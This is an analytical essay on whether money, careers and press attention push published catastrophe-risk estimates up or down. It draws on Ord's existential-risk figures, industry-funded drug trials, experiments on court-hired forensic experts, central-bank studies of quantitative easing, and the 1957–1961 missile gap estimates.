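# Do Money, Careers and Media Attention Push Catastrophe Estimates Up?

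## What the claim says and what would show it

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability, or a count that implies one, of an event that would kill a large part of humanity or do comparable harm. Philosophers, forecasters and scientists have published such estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians and donors quote them when they argue about what to spend on prevention. The estimates vary enormously. One explanation is that people who publish high numbers stand to gain grants, posts, book contracts or television interviews, so the numbers drift upwards. People can also benefit from publishing reassuring estimates, so anyone who dislikes a low number can explain it the same way.

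The best-known figures come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, which includes a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Ord gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics 1 in 10,000, and asteroids and comets 1 in a million. His estimate for AI is more than half of the total and a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war.

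Other people's figures vary widely. Aird (2020) compiled them in a public database, and the table below takes one low and one high figure from it for each of Ord's main risks. The low figures come from the philosopher William MacAskill, from James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of Ord's book, and from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The high figures come from the astronomer Martin Rees, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and the median answers at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk.

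| Risk | Ord, next 100 years | A low figure | A high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 (about 17%) | 1% (MacAskill) | 50% (Rees, for the end of present civilisation) |
| AI | 1 in 10 (10%) | 0.05% (Fodor) | 50% (Shlegeris) |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 (about 3%) | 0.0002% (Fodor, extinction only) | 2% (2008 conference, extinction only) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.005% (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 1% (2008 conference, extinction only) |

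Fodor's and Shlegeris's estimates for AI, written in the same year, differ by a factor of a thousand. Fodor's and Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different time spans, and because extinction is a narrower event than existential catastrophe. Definitions can change an estimate a good deal. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, fifty times his figure for a nuclear war that ends humanity's prospects, but no difference in definition explains a factor of ten thousand.

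Most of the estimators admit that their numbers are rough. Fodor asked readers not to take his very seriously. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who put the loss from badly aligned AI at about 10% of the future's value, called that figure "kind of a random number". Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that margin surprisingly narrow.

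### Why a reward could move them

An insurer who overstates the risk of car crashes loses customers to one who gets it right, because anyone can count last year's crashes. Catastrophe estimates have no similar check. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and point out that none has ever happened. They think near-misses, statistical extrapolation and technological trends can be used as evidence instead. That is fair for nuclear war, where there have been near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, but less convincing for AI. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. If he had used 5% instead of 20%, his estimate would have been 2.5%, and nobody could have pointed to data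 he had misread.

Asteroid estimates are the exception. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. It is hard to imagine funding shifting the asteroid estimate by a factor of a hundred without other astronomers noticing.

Nobody can check an estimate for the year 2100 today, either. One substitute is to ask whether people who forecast short-term questions accurately tend to give high or low estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers, out of 172, from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long-run risks were all close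 to zero.

Scoring more forecasts would not help much, and a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor explains why. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports anything below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, F's expected advantage is on the order of 0.01 on those events, or about 0.0001 averaged over all events. Chance variation in the scores is so much larger that telling F from G with confidence would take something like a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

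The logarithmic rule also penalizes errors unevenly. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses infinitely many points, so anyone with only a vague range in mind does better to report its upper end. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as one reason to suspect that estimates are inflated. But extinction would leave no one to penalize, and *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions forecasters who joke about betting low on such questions for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate, but set those reasons aside because they hold that people who want restrictive policies carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule for policy, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

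### What there is to gain

Five rewards come up again and again in this dispute: grants, the survival of an organisation, jobs, book sales and press attention.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, report that institutions studying existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, and that the field relies disproportionately on billionaires and millionaires, who often hold advisory positions too. With so few donors, each donor's opinion has a lot of influence. Conversely, a company facing expensive regulation has an obvious reason to pay for research that finds little danger.

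An organisation that depends on a single donor may not survive if that donor leaves. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recounts that the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and that nuclear experts had to find other careers when it pulled out. In the same talk he judged that nuclear risk had gone up, so his estimate rose even though funding had fallen. This is one man's judgement, however, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was among his reasons. An AI developer, by contrast, depends for its survival on the message that its products are safe enough to sell.

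Jobs follow the same pattern. A safety institute wants staff who think the danger is real, and a company that builds the technology wants staff who are willing to build it. People can also choose careers based on the estimates. Aird asked whether Ord's table should lead readers to change where they work and donate, for example by shifting towards preventing dystopian scenarios. Ord included those scenarios in a mixed group of man-made risks and estimated the group's combined risk at 1 in 50, twenty times his figure for nuclear war.

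In the press, Ord's 1 in 6 "drew headlines", according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). But the investor Marc Andreessen also drew headlines in June 2023, when he told people to stop "freaking out" about AI in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Guzman (2023) covered it for Fortune in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Publishers also put out both alarming and reassuring books, and they can sell the reassuring ones just as readily.

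The accusation resurfaced in autumn 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, charged that such predictions "generate press and impress potential investors". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the industry had set the terms of the debate. Others suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. The sceptics got media coverage too. Marx's essay appeared behind a paywall, one day after the same outlet had run the opposite case by Nate Soares, and Ball's appeared in a magazine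 that sells subscriptions.

A high risk estimate also doesn't always help a fundraiser's argument. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that across a range of assumptions, a high risk weakens the claim that prevention has astronomical value. If humanity faces a 20% existential risk every century, it can expect to last about five centuries, so getting it safely through this one secures only a fairly short future. The case for astronomical value depends on the risk being high now and falling sharply later.

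### Four routes from a reward to a number

Political scientists use the term threat inflation for presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would support. A reward could raise the published estimates in at least four ways. Most of them don't require anyone to exaggerate, though people usually picture threat inflation as exaggerating for money.

Selection means that rewards determine who enters a field, who stays and who is heard, without anyone changing their estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people become AI researchers largely because they already believe AI can change the world, and that such people reasonably take the possibility of harmful changes seriously too.

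Influence means that a reward changes the estimate a person gives. This need not involve lying. A researcher who honestly cannot choose between 3% and 10% may well know which figure her funder finds more interesting. The reward can also be social. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety people to signal "identity and commitment to the cause". They offer this as an observation and have no data on how many people have changed their estimates because of it.

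Filtering happens after people have produced their results. If five honest teams estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%, their average is 2.9%. If a sponsor publicises only the two highest estimates, the public sees an average of 6.5%. Filtering can also happen without a sponsor, because a person who looks into a danger and finds it negligible seldom writes a book about it. A list of the greatest threats will also tend to overstate the top one, since a threat can rank first because its risk was greatly overestimated.

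Framing concerns which number people ask for and then quote. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the answer as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Anyone who commissions such a survey and wants a particular answer can therefore push the result toward it by choosing how to ask the question.

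Framing also happens by accident. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, defines extinction as the complete loss of the species and gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of it. Ord's figure also covers outcomes such as collapses and dystopias that leave many people alive. Presenting it as the odds of extinction makes the number more frightening, but there is no sign that anyone gained by it.

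### Selection with numbers

Selection alone can produce a large gap, even when everyone gives an honest opinion. Suppose 100 researchers have all thought about some danger. Sixty put its probability at 1%, thirty at 10% and ten at 50%. Their mean estimate is 8.6% and their median is 1%.

Now a field grows up around the danger, with salaries and conferences, and the more worried people are keener to join. Suppose it attracts 5% of those who say 1%, 30% of those who say 10% and 60% of those who say 50%. That makes 3 + 9 + 6 = 18 members, with a mean of

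(3 × 1% + 9 × 10% + 6 × 50%) / 18 ≈ 22%

and a median of 10%. Nobody changed a figure. The 82 people who stayed outside average 5.7%, so a survey would find the insiders nearly four times as worried as the outsiders, and a journalist could truthfully report that the people paid to study the danger give much higher numbers.

Hiring that favors optimists would lower the average in the same way. If a company hired 60% of those who say 1%, 30% of those who say 10% and 10% of those who say 50%, its 46 recruits would give an average estimate of 3.8%.

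Influence could produce the same 22%. If 18 people were chosen for the job by lot, their expected average would be 8.6%. If the job then raised their figures by an average of 13 percentage points, a survey taken afterwards would again find a mean of about 22%. Finding that funded people give high figures therefore doesn't show that funding raised them. That finding is a funding effect, a statistical link between who pays for research and what the research concludes, of the kind best known from drug trials. It could arise because people with high figures took the jobs or because the jobs raised their figures. The insiders could also be right, since the six who say 50% may have joined because they had studied the evidence more closely than anyone else.

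### What would tell the routes apart

The simplest check is to compare people who have the reward with people who judged the same question from similar evidence without it. The usual comparison group is superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, their median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. The groups differ in training and outlook as well as pay, so this eightfold gap doesn't show that pay is the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the forecasting community overlaps with circles that worry about AI, so it may not be a neutral comparison group.

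Following the same person before and after payment is a better test. Their estimate should change if money influences it, but not if the people who get paid simply held high estimates already. However, the estimate can also change for other reasons, since a new job brings new colleagues and more time to read, and AI may have advanced in the meantime. People can also adjust their views before they apply. And an estimate that never changes shows that the money didn't affect it, but not that the person was impartial to begin with. They may have researcher allegiance, a prior belief in a conclusion that a researcher holds whether or not anyone pays for it.

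Random assignment would deal with most of this. A funder with more good applicants than grants could choose recipients by lottery, then ask winners and losers for their estimates a year later. Since chance decided who got the money, a lasting difference between the two groups would be an effect of the grant. But the experiment would not show whether the winners had shifted their estimates to suit their funder or had used the money to learn more.

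Studies whose findings went against their funder's views are weaker evidence but much easier to find. When a foundation that worries about a danger pays for a study and publishes a low estimate, the funding did not determine that result. A single case cannot rule out selective publication, because outsiders don't know which studies went unpublished. The case is stronger evidence if the funder committed to publishing before it saw the result.

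The remaining test is to compare estimates with what happened, but extinction will never provide an outcome we can use. Smaller alarms can be checked. For example, someone could eventually count the Soviet Union's missiles. Even then, a wrong estimate doesn't prove that self-interest influenced it, since the intelligence may have been poor or an honest estimator unlucky. To show that it did, we would need to find that people who stood to gain from a high count erred further upwards than others who saw the same evidence.

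## Drug trials, court experts and central banks

In medicine, criminal law and economics, many people answer nearly the same question while working for different payers. Researchers have used this to measure how much conclusions vary with the payer, and in one experiment they assigned the payer at random.

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 studies that had grouped trials of drugs or medical devices by who paid for them. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was written for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. Trials funded by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable efficacy results as trials funded by others, and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions. If 60 in every 100 independent trials had favourable efficacy results, about 76 in every 100 company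 trials would. Findings about harm did not differ reliably between the two groups.

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a risk-of-bias assessment. They check whether patients were randomly assigned to the drug, whether patients and doctors knew who had it, how many patients dropped out, and whether the investigators reported every outcome they had measured. Company-sponsored trials did about as well as the others on these points, and were better at preventing patients and doctors from knowing who had the drug. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard assessments cannot explain.

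### How a trial can favour its sponsor without fraud

The gap is easier to understand given who does the work. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, reports that 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for a fee. Company statisticians often do the analysis and hired writers often produce the first draft, so the sponsor usually controls the study as well as funding it.

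Suppose a company has a new blood-pressure pill that works about as well as the best existing one. It has to choose a comparator, the treatment that the other patients in the trial receive, and a placebo is easier to beat than a good rival pill. If the company does test against the rival, it can give the rival at a low dose, which makes its own pill look stronger, or at a high dose, which causes more side effects. It also has to choose an outcome measure. Blood pressure will probably fall within weeks, whereas showing that patients have fewer heart attacks could take years. A short trial will also miss any harm that takes a year to appear. These choices can all pass the checklist, because the investigators can answer their question well even if they picked one that suits the company.

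At the publication stage, the company can filter its results by leaving unfavourable trials unpublished. Something like this happened with antidepressants. Companies had to submit their trials to regulators, so researchers could compare the submitted trials with the published ones. Sismondo reports that positive trials were much more likely to be published. Some were published several times.

The wording of the conclusions is the last place to influence a study. The Cochrane authors' list of ways to do so runs from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). In their review, conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in company trials as in other trials, though that figure is based on only six studies.

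A drug company drops weak candidates before it pays for a large trial, so its drugs may win more often partly because they are better. The Cochrane ratios of 1.27 and 1.34 therefore mix the effect of this selection with the influence of industry money. Sismondo is too quick to conclude that the figures can only mean industry money biases trials, on the grounds that independent trials have no reason to lean consistently either way. Better drugs would not explain conclusions that go beyond the results, however, so the weaker agreement between results and conclusions in industry-funded trials is stronger evidence of bias, even though it rests on only six studies.

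More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, published in 2023, reports results for 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the 303 trials funded only by companies and in 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. Both figures may be high partly because the trials were chosen for being heavily cited, and a drug that fails tends to attract less attention.

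In some fields the gap doesn't appear. Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013), in *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, looked at 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres that feed them. They found no significant link between funding and most outcomes or the authors' overall conclusions. But only 11 of the trials had a declared funder from outside the industry, so the study could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Cochrane found.

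### The term "funding effect" and a dispute about it

Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, uses "funding effect" to mean the influence of commercial sponsorship on research findings. This makes influence part of the definition, although the studies he describes mostly established a statistical link. Social scientists began looking for such a link in the early 1990s by asking whether private or public funding accounted for differences between similar studies. Medical journals had started requiring authors to disclose their financial interests in 1984, and Krimsky says nobody was asking about the effect of those interests before then.

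In one of Krimsky's examples, scientists who acknowledged tobacco industry support typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved mental performance, while those who reported no such support were more evenly split. Krimsky thinks disclosure is necessary but not enough. It replaces "secrecy of bias" with "openness of bias", and a reader who learns who funded a study still doesn't know how far to adjust its result.

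Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane authors, wants reviewers to count funding as a separate risk of bias. She told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". The epidemiologist Jonathan Sterne had argued against this in a 2013 editorial for Cochrane. He said that money can change a result only through people's actions, such as choosing a weak comparator or holding back a trial, so reviewers should look for those faults directly. He said that also marking a trial down for its funding would penalise sound company trials and risk counting the same fault twice.

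Sterne is right about the mechanism, but his advice works only when reviewers can find the fault, and they can't inspect an unpublished trial. The funder's name is then a poor warning, but it may be the only one available.

### Court experts who scored the same offenders

Drug companies don't choose their investigators at random, so the trial evidence can't show how a payer affects one person's judgement. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this effect experimentally in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* Their experiment is also closer to risk estimation than any drug trial, because the participants had to judge how dangerous somebody was.

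Earlier studies of real court cases had found that opposing experts gave the same sex offender different scores, which tended to favor their own side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, set out two explanations. Lawyers might hire experts who already lean their way (selection), or experts might start to lean toward a side once it has hired them (influence).

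Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the team separated the two. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk instruments if they returned three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. The 108 who came back met a retired lawyer who was helping the researchers and pretended to be working on a large case about detaining sex offenders after their sentences. He told a random half of the experts that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence, and gave each a 15-minute talk to match. Everyone then scored the same three main files, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the case was invented.

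One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is scored out of 40 and requires the evaluator to judge traits such as superficial charm. The other, the Static-99R, relies more on recorded facts such as previous convictions. On all three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores that averaged about three points higher than those from the defence's experts. The largest difference between the two sides' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the sides.

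The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, whereas ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Six points can matter in court, where 30 is the usual threshold for considering an offender dangerous. The effect on the Static-99R was weaker. It was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to RSOL Wisconsin's blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013).

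Both sides offered the same fee, so the experiment does not show that more money buys a higher score. The experts differed in which side they thought they were working for and in what the lawyer had told them. He had also hinted at future work, which gave them some reason to please him. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but selection can't explain the gap, because the researchers assigned the experts to sides at random.

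The experts didn't notice the bias in themselves. After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to it. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. So a researcher's sincere denial that a grant has affected her estimate is weak evidence either way.

Selection also occurs in this profession. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists about their views on the death penalty and whom they would work for in a capital case. Sixty-eight percent would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and they were much more opposed to the death penalty than the 68%. Nobody would refuse only the defence. This is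 weaker evidence than Murrie's because the 9% amounts to 18 people and the survey asked about hypothetical choices. Neal argues that the two effects can add up when an expert who already leans one way takes a job that pushes her further.

A newer experiment gave a more mixed result. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. They randomly told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Among those using the standard German method, participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at 28 out of 100 on average, and those working for the defence rated it at 22. Across the whole sample, the differences between the sides fell just short of statistical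 significance.

But the sides did differ in which evidence they found most compelling, and the defence's participants gave more weight to points against the allegation. Asking people to fill in a table comparing rival hypotheses made no significant difference. The result is borderline, and many participants were students earning a voucher worth a few euros. In earlier attempts to create the same bias, one team succeeded and another failed using the same letters.

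Experts can also favour a side in how they frame an accurate score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that how they reported scores depended on the side they usually worked for. An evaluator has to choose which group of past offenders to compare a person with, and the same score implies a different rate of reoffending in each group.

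### Central banks judging their own policy

Central bank economists assess their own employer's policies. After 2008 many central banks turned to quantitative easing, creating money to buy bonds in the hope of raising output and inflation. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues, 2020) collected 54 studies of whether it worked in the United States, Britain and the euro area. The table gives the average estimates, with medians in brackets.

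| Estimate | At least one central-bank author | No central-bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rise in output | 1.75% (1.53%) | 1.00% (1.00%) |
| Peak rise in output for purchases worth 1% of GDP | 0.28% (0.18%) | 0.11% (0.10%) |
| Peak rise in prices | 1.79% (1.17%) | 0.54% (0.40%) |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

Fabo and colleagues followed the careers of central bankers whose job histories they could trace, which gave them 33 author-paper pairs. They ranked jobs on a six-point scale. A one-standard-deviation higher estimate of the peak effect on output was associated with an improvement of about 0.6 of a rank, a little more than half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. This looks like a reward for the convenient answer, but 33 pairs is a very small sample. Estimates of inflation showed no such link. The link with output lost significance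 when the team added authors whose job titles had not changed within five years. The team attributed this to out-of-date CVs and fixed review periods.

The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed the policy, so if economists lean towards their managers' views, Bundesbank economists should find smaller effects. Their papers reported a peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points below the academics' average, while other central banks reported effects above it. However, only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Bundesbank estimates of the effect on inflation were higher than the academics'.

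Managers have the opportunity to influence results. Fabo and colleagues sent a survey to 54 central banks, and 24 answered. Nine of those said that management reviewed every draft paper before release. But the researchers note that review can simply improve a paper, and that economists who believe in policy interventions may prefer to work at central banks in the first place. They also leave open whose estimates are closer to the truth.

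Weale and Wieladek made the main criticism in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, published in the Journal of Banking & Finance in 2024. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and the 54 studies include their own. They argued that the original analysis gives too much weight to a handful of very large central-bank estimates because it squares each error. When they used methods that limit the influence of outliers, the gap between central bankers and academics shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The findings about promotion and the more positive wording of central bankers' abstracts held up.

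In a 2023 reply, Fabo and colleagues said they saw no reason to play down the outliers. The five papers with the largest effects on output had all appeared in respected journals and averaged over 200 citations. Citations show that central banks and other economists took these estimates seriously, but not that the estimates are accurate. The medians in the table still show a gap in the same direction, so the disagreement is about the size of the gap and whether 54 studies are enough to establish it.

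### Allegiance without payment

If people who already believe in quantitative easing go to work at central banks, their results may reflect that belief, known as researcher allegiance, rather than a reward. Psychotherapy researchers have studied allegiance for decades because many of them test a therapy they invented or trained in.

In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons of one therapy with another and rated how strongly the investigators favoured each. The correlation between the investigators' preference and the therapy that did better was 0.85, which would mean that preference predicts most of the variation in results. In 2013 Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses and found a much weaker average correlation, about 0.26, or roughly 7% of the variation. They also found that reviewers who believed in this effect, known as allegiance bias, tended to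 report a stronger link, so reviewers' own beliefs seem to affect their results too.

Such a correlation doesn't prove that preference distorts results. Therapists may come to favour a therapy because they have seen it work, and enthusiasts may deliver it better. Either way, disclosing who funded the study would not reveal the preference.

### What carries over to catastrophe estimates

A drug company earns money when its product does well in a trial. A foundation that funds research on nuclear war or AI usually sells nothing that becomes more valuable when the estimated risk goes up. The comparison with drug trials fits better when an AI company funds research on the safety of its own systems, and in that case one would expect reassuring results.

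Foundations could still influence the research they fund, even though they have no product to sell. A central bank doesn't sell quantitative easing either, but its managers have defended the policy in public and would be embarrassed to learn that it had failed. Someone who has directed millions of dollars towards preventing a catastrophe is in a similar position if a grantee concludes that the danger is negligible. But grantmakers generally have less power over university researchers than a central bank's managers have over its economists, whose papers they can block and whose promotions they decide.

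Court experts' allegiance to the side that hired them may be the closer comparison for grantees. In Murrie's experiment, both sides paid the same fee, and a short talk with a lawyer was enough to make the experts' scores differ. A researcher who belongs to a community that is worried about AI, and likes the people in it, might be under similar pressure even if her salary is secure. So might a sceptic whose colleagues find the subject ridiculous. If so, moving researchers from foundation grants to public money would change their estimates less than critics of the foundations expect.

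Estimators also have more freedom than drug investigators. A trial has a control group and a written protocol, and a regulator may demand the data. Somebody estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe chooses the definition, the time period, the arguments to include and how to weigh them, and can defend almost any combination. The court experiments suggest that this freedom matters. Palo Alto University notes that the effect Murrie found was stronger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, which leaves less to the evaluator's judgement. A catastrophe estimate leaves more to judgement than either. In the German study, participants differed more clearly in the evidence they stressed than in the ratings they gave, which is a reason to read an estimator's argument as well as the number.

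None of the measured effects converts directly into a correction for catastrophe estimates, but a rough calculation shows how much a similar bias could matter. People's estimates of AI risk range over several orders of magnitude. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations, the largest in Murrie's experiment, would separate two opposing camps by a factor of 10^0.85, or about 7. If each camp had moved equally far from a neutral starting point, each would be off by a factor of about 2.7, and a neutral 1% would become 2.7% in one camp and 0.4% in the other. The factor of ten is an assumption, and the result is not an estimate of how biased either camp is. But it shows that a bias no larger than the one Murrie's team found in court experts could account for a severalfold disagreement about extinction.

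## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies forecast how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union would soon be able to fire at the United States. Their forecasts were far too high, as a later count of the missiles showed, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. Like the court experts in Murrie's experiment, the agencies judged the same evidence while working for different sides, since some stood to gain money from a high count and others from a low one.

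An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In the 1950s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could defend against one in flight. A National Intelligence Estimate was the US government's agreed, secret judgement on a question such as how many ICBMs the Soviets would have. The staff of the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted it from contributions by all the intelligence agencies, including those of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and a board of agency heads approved it. Board members could dissent in footnotes, so a service's own figure often appears beside the joint one in the declassified texts.

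The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, report that Washington responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Officials had to decide how many missiles to buy, and the obvious comparison was with how many the Soviets would have. Gresham writes that the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built.

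### What the agencies forecast

Two months after Sputnik, the CIA (1957) and the other agencies wrote in a special estimate that they expected the Soviets to have a first capability of 10 prototype missiles with trained crews between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. In a footnote, the analysts admitted that they had chosen the figures of 10 and 500 arbitrarily.

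The table compares the main forecasts with the actual number of missiles. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, counts two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts the true number behind the controversy at four.

| Forecast made | For | Air Force | CIA or joint estimate | Army and Navy | Soviet ICBMs deployed |
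|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 100 | no separate figure | 2 |
| February 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 2 at most |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 185 | 140–200 | about 140 | about 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 200 | 150 | 50 | about 4 |
| September 1961 | mid- to late 1961 | about 50 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 4 |

The 500 and the 100 in the top row both appear in the timetable that the agencies issued jointly in December 1957, though Thielmann attributes the 500 to the Air Force and the 100 to the CIA, as people usually do. Under that timetable, the Soviets would have 500 missiles by mid-1960 if the first arrived in mid-1958 and the build-up took two years, or by mid-1962 if the first arrived later and the build-up was slower. The Air Force's figure was therefore the fastest version of a forecast that the other agencies had also accepted.

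The services disagreed more about later years. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964* (February 1960) gave a joint forecast of 350–450 missiles on launchers for mid-1963, and the Air Force dissented with 640. Six months later, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency chose one. For mid-1963 the CIA director's choice implied 400 launchers, the Air Force's 700, and the Army's and Navy's 200. The corresponding figures for mid-1961 are in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

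### Shared evidence and separate budgets

Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimates, wrote a talking paper about them for the agency in 1968. He states there that the agencies shared all their evidence (the paper is preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, 1970). That makes the missile gap close to a natural experiment, because agencies with different budgets were working from the same evidence.

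In August 1960 the analysts conceded that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were building ICBMs, and could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. They had to reason from what Soviet planners might want and what Soviet industry could do. The annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), for instance, estimated that one large factory could make 10–15 missiles a month at its peak, which would give some 200–300 by mid-1961, but the analysts had not found such a factory. The activity at the test range was consistent with hardly any deployment before 1961, with a steady build-up since early 1960, or with a small early force and a larger one to follow. This evidence left an estimator at least as much room for judgment as a psychologist has when scoring the psychopathy checklist.

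The services' estimates of Soviet missiles roughly matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and land-based missiles, gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest, and the CIA, which bought no missiles, came out in the middle. The services also disagreed about bombers. In the advance copy of the February 1960 conclusions that the State Department has published, the joint forecast for mid-1964 is 120 Soviet heavy bombers, while the Air Force expected 200 and the Army 75.

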